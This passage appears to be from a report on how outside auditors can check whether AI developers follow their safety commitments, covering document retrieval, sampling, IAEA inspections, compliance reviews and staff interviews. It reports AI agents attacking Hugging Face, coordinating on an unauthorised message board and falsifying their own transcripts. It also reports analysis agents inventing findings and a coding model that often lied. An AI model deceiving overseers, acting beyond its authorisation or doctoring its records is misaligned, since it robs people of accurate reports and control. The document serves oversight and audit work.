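A right to the files does not help much if the auditor cannot find the important ones. The classic measurement of this problem, *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985), tested how well two defence lawyers in a lawsuit could find what they needed in just under 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 pages. The lawyers used STAIRS, an IBM program that searched the full text of every document.

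The lawyers made 51 requests for information. Two paralegals who knew the case turned each request into searches, sent the results to the lawyer, and revised the searches until the lawyer confirmed in writing that the results were satisfactory. This meant the lawyer believed the search had found more than 75% of the relevant documents, the share the lawyers had decided was essential to the defence.

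Blair and Maron then looked for relevant documents that the searches had missed by taking random samples from parts of the archive that seemed likely to contain them. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing that they came from outside their own results. The researchers used 11 of the requests to check their methods and scored the other 40 for recall, the share of all relevant documents that a search finds. Recall averaged 20% and ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%. These figures were maximums, because the researchers could not count relevant documents in the parts of the archive they did not sample.

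The lawyers knew the case well, but they could judge a search only by the documents it returned. On average 79% of those were relevant, so the results looked good even though the lawyers couldn't tell how many relevant documents the search had missed. In five further tests the lawyers did the searching themselves. Their average recall was 15%, compared with 11% for the paralegals on the same requests, a difference that was not statistically significant.

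Confidence in the search affected the outcome of the lawsuit. Blair, one of the researchers, identified the case in *STAIRS Redux* (1996) as a $237 million suit over the construction of BART, the San Francisco area's rail system. The city settled partly because the defence had persuaded it that the defence had better control of the evidence.

IBM had claimed recall of 80% to 90% in its internal studies. The information scientist Gerard Salton thought the low figures were typical of systems in real use, and even good. Search software has improved greatly since then, and a language model can recognise a memo about an exception that never uses the word, so the 20% figure isn't a reliable guide to an AI developer's archive. The lawyers' misjudgment is more relevant, because people who search with modern tools still see only what the tools return.

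### From the first request to the signed answer

An auditor should begin by asking about decisions, because the people who write documents choose their titles and vocabulary. The lawyers in Blair and Maron's study wanted every document about an accident. Critics of those responsible called it an accident, but people who were involved, and perhaps to blame, wrote about an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". One set of minutes opened with "We all know why we're here".

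If an auditor asks the example developer for its exceptions policy, the company may honestly reply that it has no document of that name, because the memo could have a title like "Launch notes, second quarter". The auditor would do better to start from the models listed in the computing records and request everything that the people who approved each release read, wrote or signed. The company would then have to account for each of the six untested models, even if the auditor did not know that any exceptions existed.

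Auditors should next ask for lists and old versions. An index of the policy system may have a gap in its numbering, or an entry for a document the auditor has not received. A version history can show that somebody deleted a line from the release checklist in March, and the earlier version will contain the line. If the company withholds a document, the index should still give its date, author and the reason for withholding it. Lawyers in American lawsuits routinely exchange such lists, called privilege logs, for material they withhold as legal advice.

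The auditor should then follow every reference in the documents to other documents, meetings, tickets and mailing lists, request any records that are missing, and repeat the process until no new references appear. If a checklist shows no problems but has a box marked "tests complete or waiver attached", the auditor should ask for every waiver.

Blair and Maron followed such a trail, starting with documents about "trap correction". In other documents they found the same thing under the names "wire warp" and "shunt correction system". These led them to the inventor, who had called it the "Roman circle method", and then to tests in another city, where everybody called it the "air truck". They searched for more than 40 hours and stopped because they had run out of time.

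By this stage the auditor knows the words staff use and can run their own searches. If the contract does not allow direct access to the archive, the auditor can specify the search terms and ask for the full list of results. One of the lawyers' requests began with three key terms, and the researchers later found 26 more words and phrases that led to relevant documents. Searches can also miss relevant documents because of misspellings, as happened in this case.

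People searching a large archive may be tempted to require several words at once, which quickly reduces recall. In Blair and Maron's example, a searcher has a 60% chance of thinking of the first word, which appears in 70% of relevant documents, so a search for that word has a 42% chance (0.6 × 0.7) of finding a given relevant document. The figures for the second word are 50% and 60%, which gives 30%. If the words occur independently, a search that requires both has only a 12.6% chance of finding the document. Several broad searches are therefore safer than one precise search, although somebody has to read the extra results.

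Signed answers come last because the auditor can now ask specific questions. The auditor learns little from a general statement that the developer "has provided all relevant documents", since the person who signs it decides what is relevant. The auditor could instead ask whether anyone used a model internally this year before its dangerous-capability tests had finished, and request a list of every case. The auditor can check that answer against the computing records, and the company would struggle to explain a false one as a misunderstanding. Whoever signs should also state which records they searched and whom they asked, because someone unaware of a case could sign a false answer in good faith.

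### Estimating what is missing

A careful request can still miss documents, so the auditor needs to estimate how many. The most direct method is to read a random sample of what the developer did not hand over. If 2% of the sample is relevant, about 2% of the remaining archive probably is too.

The method works badly when the relevant documents are rare. Suppose 30 of the example developer's 500,000 documents mention the exception, and the developer has handed over none of them. If the auditor reads a random sample of 1,000 from the 500,000, the chance that it includes at least one of the 30 is about 6%.

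A random sample that contains no relevant documents is weak evidence that the archive has none. Suppose an archive of 500,000 documents contains 30 relevant ones, and an auditor reads 1,000 documents chosen at random and finds none of the 30. The auditor can say with 95% confidence only that the archive holds at most about 1,500 relevant documents, fifty times the true number, because a sample of 1,000 would miss all 1,500 about 5% of the time (0.997^1,000 ≈ 0.05). To have a 95% chance of including even one of the 30, the auditor would have to read about 47,500 documents, almost a tenth of the archive.

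Blair and Maron faced a milder version of this problem. For most requests, fewer than 2% of the documents were relevant, so they sampled the parts of the archive that looked most promising. Suppose 24 of the 30 documents are in the release teams' folder of 10,000. A random sample of 1,000 from that folder has about a 92% chance of including at least one. But the auditor has to choose the right folder, and finding none in the sample gives no evidence about the other 490,000 documents.

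Another method estimates how many documents are missing by comparing two independent searches. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many fish live in a lake. Suppose one team searches the archive by keyword and finds 12 documents about the exception. A second team starts from the names of people who approve releases and finds 10, including four that the first team found. The second team found a third of the first team's documents, so its 10 are probably about a third of the total, which would be 30. In general, the estimated total is the first count times the second count, divided by the overlap. Between them the teams have found 18 different documents, so about 12 are still missing.

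With numbers this small, the estimate is rough. An overlap of three would give a total of 40, and an overlap of five would give 24. A more serious problem arises if the searches are not independent. If both teams used similar keywords, they might have eight documents in common, and the formula would give a total of 15. The teams would have found 14 and would think only one was missing, when in fact 16 were. If the developer had removed a document from the archive before either search, neither team could find it and the formula would not count it.

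The two searches should therefore use records that different people control. Computing logs and release papers are a good pair, because the people who keep the logs usually have no part in approving releases.

### What nuclear inspectors learned in Iraq

Nuclear inspectors have faced the same problem with countries. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks both "the correctness and the completeness" of what governments declare about their nuclear material. A declaration is correct if the declared material is where the government says it is and has not gone into weapons, and complete if there is no undeclared material or activity.

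For years the IAEA concentrated on what governments had declared. In Iraq, inspectors visited the declared facilities at the Tuwaitha research centre twice a year. These took up little more than a quarter of the site (IAEA Bulletin, 1992). After the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme, partly close to the facilities they had been visiting (Office of Technology Assessment, *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 1995). Careful inspection of the declared facilities had not revealed what was happening on the rest of the site.

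Over the next two years the agency's governing bodies reaffirmed that inspectors had the right and the duty to look for undeclared material, according to the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*. In 1997 the board approved a model for a supplementary agreement, the Additional Protocol, to help inspectors detect secret activities.

The agency now draws two different conclusions. For countries that have the additional agreement and comply with it, the agency can conclude that all nuclear material is in peaceful use. It had done so for 72 countries by the end of 2020, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*. For 78 countries without the agreement, the agency concluded only that "declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" in its statement for 2006, which the Acronym Institute reproduces.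 Iran received this narrower finding for 2006, and the agency said it had been unable to resolve questions about the completeness of Iran's declarations.

An AI auditor can separate its conclusions in the same way. "The 114 release records we examined were accurate" is a finding about correctness. It does not show that the company tested every internal release. Nuclear inspectors have two advantages over most AI auditors. Treaties give them a right of entry, and nuclear work leaves physical traces that are hard to remove, whereas a company can delete a memo. The closest equivalent to those traces at an AI developer is computing use.

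### The investigation of the Hugging Face incident

An investigation in the summer of 2026 shows how these tests work with a real company's records. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let in three outside researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They studied the conduct of AI agents rather than a company policy, but they had the same problem as a policy auditor because OpenAI held all the records. Their main evidence was transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and messages that agents had sent one another on an unauthorised message board.

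OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request. The scope excluded the quality of the company's own investigation and the effectiveness of its safeguards. The agents' activity had gone on for two months, but The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reported that OpenAI limited the inquiry to the week of the attack. The official dates were somewhat wider, from 26 June to 13 July, though almost every transcript the researchers reviewed dated from 7 July or later. METR had estimated that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The plan allowed two days on site, but the researchers worked there for six, over three visits.

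| Visit | Records OpenAI supplied | What the researchers knew about completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July, as planned | About 80 selected transcripts, then about 200 more; the full message store arrived late on the last day | Too little to draw confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so transcripts, with answers about how OpenAI had selected them | The transcripts covered a minority of the relevant activity, roughly 30% by OpenAI's later estimate |
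| 15–16 August | 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, for a total of about 1,300 | The transcripts covered a little over 90% of activity on the message board |

To measure the gap, the researchers took 100 random messages from the board on their second visit and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the researchers could trace only three of those. OpenAI searched in more detail and found six. It then repeated the test on a larger sample, which included about 300 messages about the attack, and traced 25% of those. On the third visit, the researchers drew another 100 messages and matched 99 to an agent in the enlarged set.

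The first sets were incomplete because OpenAI's staff had searched for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain, and so found mainly the conduct they already knew to look for. The final set came from a simple search for every transcript that mentioned the message board, similar to one Wijk and colleagues had outlined in a proposal to OpenAI. A policy auditor can likewise ask for all internal releases instead of all releases that broke the rules.

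The researchers had no power to compel disclosure. After the first visit, they proposed collecting more data but offered to continue with what they had if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose to continue, saying a complete set would take much longer. After the next draft warned that important events might be missing, OpenAI collected the larger set and invited them back. Publishing a measured gap probably gave the company a stronger reason to fill it than a general complaint would have.

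The late transcripts changed the findings. The researchers did not learn until the third visit that some agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts. They found this in more than 7% of the set. The cases were small and easy to spot, but the researchers could not rule out better-hidden ones. OpenAI had attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the researchers saw no sign otherwise, but an unredacted transcript can still contain false entries.

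Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. They used about $400,000 worth of free computing. The agents wrote more than a thousand pages. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Wijk told reporters that the AI analysis was "very credulous" about the reasoning of the agents in the transcripts.

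GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, so the researchers had to consider whether it might mislead them about what other agents had done. They noticed no lies but were not confident they would have caught one. They had no time to read much of the output from some of their searches. Even so, they judged that they could not have completed the investigation in the time available without AI. An auditor who uses AI to read a developer's archive could reduce the risk by using another company's model and checking by hand a random sample of the documents it dismissed.

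OpenAI commented on several drafts before publication on 26 August. It could redact any non-public information apart from the broad scope and terms of the work. The private version contained more than a hundred verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public report to thirty, so the researchers paraphrased others and marked where they had done so. They stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also changed the structure, emphasis and tone in response to the company's comments. Those edits are harder for readers to assess because the earlier drafts are not public.

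## Testing whether the written rules are the rules followed

An auditor who has a developer's written rules still has to find out whether staff follow them. Auditors distinguish between whether a rule is well designed, meaning that following it would achieve its purpose, and whether it operates, meaning that people follow it in practice. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how auditors test both for each important control, which is a policy, process or technical measure that changes a risk.

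The example developer's testing rule is well designed, because staff who followed it would learn about a model's dangerous capabilities before anyone at the company relied on the model. But staff did not follow it in 6 of the 120 internal releases. Gomez and colleagues point to the same gap between policy and practice at Equifax, a credit agency. It had risk registers and policies for handling incidents, but it left known vulnerabilities unpatched, and attackers used them in a large data breach in 2017.

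Auditors can judge the design of a procedure from its documentation alone. METR did this when it reviewed OpenAI's plan for testing whether someone could retrain the model gpt-oss-120b to a dangerous level of ability, and it recommended changes to the method. But a review of documentation cannot establish that staff followed the method. For that, auditors need records of particular decisions and people who will talk about them.

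### Tracing in both directions

An auditor can start from a rule and look for the decisions it should have governed. At the example developer, the auditor would ask for evidence that staff kept the promise to test every model. The company would produce 114 test reports, each matching a release, with the dates in the right order. The six untested releases have no reports, so the auditor would not find them from the reports. Even with a full list of releases, the auditor would learn only that six broke the rule, and not that there was an exception, because this method only checks rules the auditor already knows about.

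The auditor can also start from a decision and look for the rule that allowed it. They pick a release, find the day staff first used the model, and ask who approved the release, what that person had read by then and what gave them the authority. For a tested release, the approver can point to a test report and a completed checklist. For an untested one, the approver must produce the exception memo, describe an unwritten habit or admit they had no authority. If the approvers of all six untested releases believed they had permission, the auditor has found a rule that allows untested releases.

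One of the tests that Gomez and colleagues suggest compares actual release decisions with the company's stated limits to find breaches and exceptions. Another looks for releases that went ahead despite a recorded, unresolved safety objection.

Auditors also need to start from the rules, because some breaches leave no decision to trace. If a framework requires a committee to review threats every quarter and the committee never meets, there will be no minutes to lead the auditor back to the requirement.

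### How many decisions to check

Reading the papers behind a decision takes time, so auditors usually check a sample. Suppose the auditor of the example developer draws 25 of the 120 releases at random. They find nothing only if all six untested releases are among the 95 they don't read. The chance of that is 95/120 × 94/119 × 93/118 × 92/117 × 91/116 × 90/115, or about 24%. The sample therefore has about a 76% chance of including at least one of the six. A sample of 47 raises the chance to 95%, and a sample of 60 to about 99%.

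A sample of 25 releases has about a 40% chance of including exactly one untested release. That may not be enough to expose the exception, because the company could explain it as a slip. After finding one, the auditor should compare first-use and test dates for all 120 releases, which takes little time if both dates are in a database. Sampling is more useful for questions that require reading, such as why somebody approved a release.

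A clean sample of releases, like a clean sample of documents, is weak evidence. If the auditor checks 25 of the 120 releases and finds none that were untested, they can conclude with roughly 95% confidence only that no more than 12 of the 120 were untested.

Auditors are more likely to find violations if they look where people have most reason to cut corners. Suppose five of the six untested releases are among the 20 that staff began using soonest after training ended. A random sample of 10 from those 20 would have a 98% chance of including at least one of the five. As with the sample from the release teams' folder, a clean result would be no evidence about releases outside the group sampled.

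All these figures assume a complete list. The chance of finding an untested release is zero if the developer has left all six off.

### Rebuilding the list of releases

The list should therefore come from records that the release teams do not control. Models run on the company's computers, so computing logs should show which model files people loaded, when, and from which accounts. Access records show when employees outside the training team first got permission to use a model. The settings of internal tools, such as coding assistants, show which model each tool ran on a given day.

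The auditor extracts every model version from these records, along with the date someone outside the training team first used it. This list will be far too long, because training produces many intermediate copies and one model may have several names. The auditor can group the copies by cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file's contents, which changes if the file does. They should also define internal use in writing before seeing the results, so that neither side can adjust the definition to fit. They then match the remaining versions to the release papers, and the company has to explain any version without papers. Gomez and colleagues suggest using fingerprints to check that the version staff tested is the version they released, which would also expose genuine test reports for the wrong model.

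Developers may already have suitable records. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document for a coding model, describes a monitoring system that covered all staff use of Codex, the company's coding agent, through "standard scaffolds". A scaffold is the software that connects a model to its tools. An auditor could ask for every model version recorded in that system and the date it first appeared. Use by a team with its own scaffold might not appear there, so the auditor would still need the computing logs.

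Routine deletion can also remove logs before auditors see them. Gomez and colleagues illustrate this with an invented audit finding in which key data had been deleted before anyone investigated. The audit contract should require the developer to suspend routine deletion from the day both sides sign.

### What a compliance review would catch

Homewood and colleagues propose that AI companies hire outsiders to review whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to commissioning such reviews by May 2025. Homewood and colleagues compare six kinds of reviewer. The Big Four accounting firms have long experience of compliance work but know little about advanced AI, while specialists such as METR know the models but had never done a compliance review, so the paper suggests that the two work together. Law firms are used to interviewing staff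 and can often protect their findings with legal privilege, which may make a company more candid with the reviewer but could also keep the findings from everyone else.

The reviewer also has to decide how to measure compliance. They can grade each promise in the framework as written, which takes little work but leaves a lot to interpretation. Or they can turn each promise into specific controls and test a random selection of them. For example, if a company promises to keep a model's safety case (the structured argument that the model is safe) accurate after release, the controls might include two named people who monitor it and a meeting after each release. The reviewer would mark each control as implemented or not. A third method grades how mature the company's processes are, but Homewood and colleagues think this probably goes beyond a compliance review.

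Controls are easier to test than promises, but under the proposal the company, or a firm it hires, writes the controls before the review starts. The example developer could turn its promise to test every model into a control such as "test results or approved waiver on file". All 120 releases could then pass, even if some had waivers instead of test results. A reviewer should compare each control with the published promise before testing the control.

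Homewood and colleagues describe three packages of increasing ambition. The last column of the table applies them to the example developer.

| Package | Evidence | Method | Likely result at the example developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimalist | High-level material, such as organisation charts, board minutes and signed statements | Grade the framework's promises as written | No breach found, because the evidence includes no release records |
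| More ambitious | Also procedures, approval emails and staff interviews | Test a short set of controls | Exception found if the list of releases is complete or an interviewee mentions it |
| Comprehensive | Also working messages, walkthroughs of procedures and system logs | Test a detailed set of controls | Exception probably found, unless the company withholds the logs |

The proviso about logs matters because Homewood and colleagues would let companies exempt sources they consider especially sensitive or burdensome to provide. They also think the first two packages are feasible for leading companies hiring a reviewer for the first time. Those packages are the least likely to expose a concealed exception.

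Homewood and colleagues concede that reviews have several drawbacks. Reviewers may leak secrets. Reviews take money and the time of managers and lawyers. A reviewer may wrongly pass a large client to keep its business, and wrongly failing a company can damage it. Staff may withhold information or move sensitive conversations to channels that leave no record. Homewood and colleagues argue that other industries have learned to manage these problems. That is a fair reply on security and expense, but it is less convincing on false passes, as the experiment with Gujarat's factory auditors showed.

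Regular reviews can lead to "review-time behavior", in which staff follow the rules more carefully when they expect a review. An auditor can reduce the effect by sampling decisions made before anyone knew about the audit.

### What internal auditors can add

Some companies already employ internal auditors to check their controls. These auditors report directly to the board and are meant to be independent of the managers whose work they examine. Gomez and colleagues argue that AI developers should have internal auditors, partly because developers can show them sensitive material without sending it outside the company.

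An outside auditor can learn a lot quickly from the developer's internal auditors. Their past reports identify controls that have failed before, and their follow-up records show whether managers fixed the problems. They also keep an inventory of every team, process and system they could examine, which helps an outsider notice areas the developer has not mentioned. If a developer will not let outsiders search its computing logs, internal auditors could run the search while the outsider watches.

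But internal auditors can share management's blind spots. They choose their work from a register of risks, and the board approves the plan. If managers think a risk is minor, the auditors may not look at it for two to three years, the typical interval for reviewing low-risk areas. In the invented register that Gomez and colleagues use as an illustration, internal misuse of an unreleased model has the lowest score of the five risks and no date for a last assessment, and none of the three audits in their sample plan is about it. An exception for internal releases could last a long time in such a company.

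Internal auditors with the right technical skills may come from the safety teams and could end up checking controls they recently helped design. Gomez and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period. Even after one, internal auditors learn the company's vocabulary. If their colleagues assume that a small trial is not "internal use", the auditors may assume it too. An outsider should ask them how they define such terms, and which audits they proposed but did not carry out.

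### GPT-5.3-Codex and the rule with two readings

Checking decisions against a rule works only if both sides agree on what the rule requires. Otherwise, a company can follow its own private reading of the rule while the public relies on a different one. This was the central issue when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026.

OpenAI treated the model as its first with "High" cybersecurity capability. It had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but could not rule it out. The company's main safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has a table that lists risks in one column and safeguards in another. For High cyber capability, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) for "large-scale internal deployment". According to the risk column, a model able to bypass OpenAI's own controls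 would be especially dangerous "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

In the system card, OpenAI said it had recently realised this wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only when a model had both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' commitments, alleged that OpenAI had broken its safety framework and therefore SB 53. Since January 2026, this California law has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and has forbidden misleading statements about compliance. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The company said that indirect tests and its own experts, including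 its Safety Advisory Group, had found no long-range autonomy in the model.

On the wording alone, the critics have a better argument than OpenAI. OpenAI's reading has some basis in the text, because the framework requires safeguards that reduce the risks it describes, and this part of the table mentions the risk of a model escaping control only together with autonomy. But the safeguards column does not include autonomy as a condition. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Soon after OpenAI published the framework in April 2025, the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment.

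The second disagreement was about whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests for this. Its system card reports that a US government testing centre saw the model keep making progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. However, the model solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. OpenAI handled uncertainty inconsistently. It assumed the model had High cyber capability because it could not rule it out, but relied on indirect tests to conclude that the model lacked long-range autonomy, which it could not measure well.

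The answer mattered because OpenAI conceded that it reviewed internal use only after the fact, and that this monitoring was not adequate for the formal safeguards report such risks would call for.

Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI had always read the rule this way. An auditor could ask for the Safety Advisory Group's papers from before the release. If the group consistently applied the autonomy condition, OpenAI drafted its rule badly. If early drafts listed misalignment safeguards as unfinished work and later ones dropped them, staff changed the rule to fit the release. The auditor might also find that nobody discussed the requirement.

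Nobody with authority had to settle the question before the release. Writing in the Midas Project's own publication, Gallagher complains in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that no independent body exists to do so. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

OpenAI promised clearer wording in future versions, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing a new one. In May, OpenAI had also published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet SB 53. The document committed OpenAI to placing each new model in a risk tier for four dangers, including loss of control. Forlini's *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026) reports that in September the Midas Project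 alleged OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without assigning those tiers. OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit the regulations. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

An auditor investigating the September allegation could ask for the tier assignments and their dates. If they exist, the dispute is about whether OpenAI had to publish them, and if they do not, nobody did the assessment OpenAI had promised.

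Other developers have also read their rules narrowly. Gallagher reports that xAI's framework barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on an honesty test. A week later the company released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, saying the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

Auditors can test a company's private reading of a rule by applying it to every past decision. Suppose the example developer says its six untested models were small trials and so were never in "internal use". If 30 of the 114 tested releases were equally small, the company has to explain why staff tested those. The auditor should report compliance under both readings, 95% on the public one and 100% on the company's.

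### Signs that the written rule is not the real one

Some patterns in the records suggest that staff are following a different rule from the written one. Each pattern can have an innocent explanation, so the auditor should check for one before drawing a conclusion.

| Sign in the records | What it may mean | Innocent explanation to check |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals dated after the model's first use | Staff release first and do the paperwork later | The approver agreed in a meeting and signed afterwards |
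| Identical justifications for different releases | Nobody considers each case, or a memo supplies the wording | The team uses a template for routine updates |
| No refusals or delays | Approval is a formality | Teams withdraw weak models before asking |
| Test results for a different version | Staff changed the model after testing it | A known rule exempts minor changes |
| Frequent use of "waiver attached" or "not applicable" | A standing exception exists | The step does not apply to those models |
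| A recorded objection with no reply before release | A manager overrode the rule | The two sides settled it in conversation |

Irregularities are more informative when auditors examine them together. At the example developer, one late approval could be a clerical error. Six late approvals with the same sentence of justification would be hard to explain without a shared source, and the auditor could search the archive for that sentence.

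Missing refusals are harder to interpret because the auditor has to know how many to expect. If a working rule would stop 5% of releases, the chance of seeing no refusals in 120 releases is about 0.2%, and the auditor should suspect that approval is automatic. If it would stop only 1%, the chance is about 30%, so the absence of refusals is no reason for concern. Gomez and colleagues suggest looking for cases in which the framework halted or substantially changed a decision. Auditors can also look for postponed launches, repeated tests and models that staff released with fewer permissions than they had requested, since a rule that people take seriously should produce some of these even without a formal refusal.

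## Interviews and whistleblower reports

Records can show that staff put six models into use before anyone had tested them, but may not show why. The quickest way to find out is to ask the people involved, if the auditor can reach them and they feel safe enough to answer.

### What staff can add to the documents

Staff can describe habits that nobody wrote down, such as reusing last month's test results for a slightly altered model. They can also explain why decisions were made. The minutes may record only that a committee approved a release, while someone who attended remembers two objections and a manager saying the launch date could not move.

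An employee can also reveal that a document exists. At the example developer, an engineer who says "ask for the launch notes from the second quarter" saves the auditor from searching 500,000 archived documents for the 30 that mention the concealed exception. The auditor can then request the notes and base the finding on them instead of on the engineer's word.

People's memories of dates and exact wording are unreliable, and people tend to describe their own past decisions favorably. Auditors should therefore use interviews mainly to learn what to check, and should rely on interviews alone only when no record is likely to exist.

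### Choosing the interviewees

Forty of the example developer's 2,000 staff know about the exception, all of them in the release teams. Suppose half of them, 20 people, would tell an auditor who asked. If the auditor picks 15 people to interview at random from the whole company, the chance of missing all 20 is about 0.99^15, or 86%. Fifteen interviews within the release teams are much more likely to reach one of the 20, because they make up a fifth of the staff there.

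| How the 15 interviewees are chosen | Chance of hearing about the exception |
|---|---|
| At random from all 2,000 staff | About 14% |
| At random from the 100 release staff | About 97% |
| At random from the 100, if only one in ten of those who know would talk | About 48% |
| By managers, from the 60 release staff who don't know | None |

An auditor choosing interviewees from the whole company would need about 280 interviews for a 95% chance of reaching someone who knows the secret. Fifteen is a realistic number for a serious audit, since METR held about that many for its study of Anthropic in autumn 2026, so the choice of teams matters a great deal. But an auditor who guesses wrongly about which team holds the secret will learn nothing from that team. Giving three of the 15 interviews to other departments, such as the staff who run the computers, offers some protection against a wrong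 guess and lowers the chance of reaching someone who knows in the release teams only to about 94%.

To sample interviewees, the auditor needs a full staff list, including contractors and people who have moved teams or left in the past year or two. Former staff often know the older rules and no longer need to please a manager, although they may have signed agreements that limit what they can say.

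### Conducting and checking an interview

The auditor should contact people directly, because a manager who passes on invitations learns whom to watch. Even if the list of interviewees is secret, it can leak through shared calendars. Suppose managers learn which 15 release staff the auditor met, and the auditor asks for the exception memo the next day. The managers can then narrow their suspects from the 40 people who knew about the memo to the six or so who were also interviewed. It is safest to interview everyone, so that managers can't use the list of interviewees to identify a source. Twenty minutes with each of the 100 release staff takes about 33 hours, which a pair of auditors could finish in a week.

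Two auditors should attend each interview, one to ask questions and one to take notes. Managers should not attend. The company's lawyers should not attend either, because they represent the company, not the employee. Employees should be free to bring their own adviser. Much of this is impossible under terms like OpenAI's, which restrict substantive discussions to approved staff and limit what an assessor may publish from those discussions.

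Before asking any questions, the auditor should tell the interviewee who will see the notes and which subjects the contract puts off limits. They should also say that a court or regulator might be able to obtain the notes, so the auditor may be unable to keep a promise of complete secrecy.

Questions about a particular event work better than questions about policy, because most people can recite the policy. The auditor might ask an engineer to describe the last release they worked on, starting from the day training ended, and then ask what would have happened if the tests had not been ready. The auditor can also ask whom the engineer would go to for permission to release anyway, since even release staff who have never heard of an exception to the policy can name that person. Other useful questions are whether anyone has told the engineer not to put something in writing, and which document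 the auditor should have requested but hasn't.

Written notes are usually better than a recording, which identifies the speaker by voice and makes people cautious. Interviewers should label the notes with a code number instead of a name, store the key separately, and distinguish what the person saw from what they heard from others. Reading the notes back at the end lets the person correct them.

The auditor has to check the interview answers. If an engineer says that the head of releases emailed a memo in the spring and that teams cited it in their tickets, the tickets should contain the reference. Several people who tell the same story may have got it from a single source, so the auditor should ask each of them how they know. Identical phrasing may mean that the company briefed its staff, so the auditor should ask for any guidance they received before the interviews.

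### OpenAI's exit agreements

The assumption that half of those who know would speak may be too optimistic. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and under the paperwork it could cancel shares they had already earned if they refused. Those who signed also agreed not to reveal that the promise existed. Outsiders learned the terms when Vox reported them in May 2024.

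One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the value of the shares he was risking at nearly $2 million. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied publicly that the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares and never would. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then reported that company documents with Altman's signature contained powers to cancel shares. He may have signed without reading the clause, but he could have known about it. OpenAI dropped the provision and told former employees it was releasing them from the promise, except where both sides had agreed not to criticise each other.

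A threat to cancel shares can work without being carried out, which weakens OpenAI's main defence that it never used this power. An auditor who searched the company's records for cancelled shares would have found none. To find the rule, the auditor would have had to read the exit paperwork or talk to someone who had left. Auditors should request every template for severance, confidentiality and settlement agreements, and ask the company to release current and former staff in writing from any clause that stops them from talking to the auditor.

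In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Anthropic acknowledged that summer that it too had put such clauses in some severance agreements. It promised in its October 2024 safety framework that no such clause would prevent anyone from raising safety concerns or disclosing the clause.

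### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

The fullest account of the dismissals is a Wall Street Journal report, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September the news site The Information published a story about the design of OpenAI's latest model, and the company began looking for the source. Security staff asked three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had set messages to disappear in their Signal chats with an outside researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, whom Balesni says the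 investigators named as the suspected leaker. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three.

In a statement that The Indian Express (2026) reproduced, OpenAI said that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said that the "significant breach of trust" went beyond what they had described in public, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, the company added that each had violated policy more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. OpenAI also said that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

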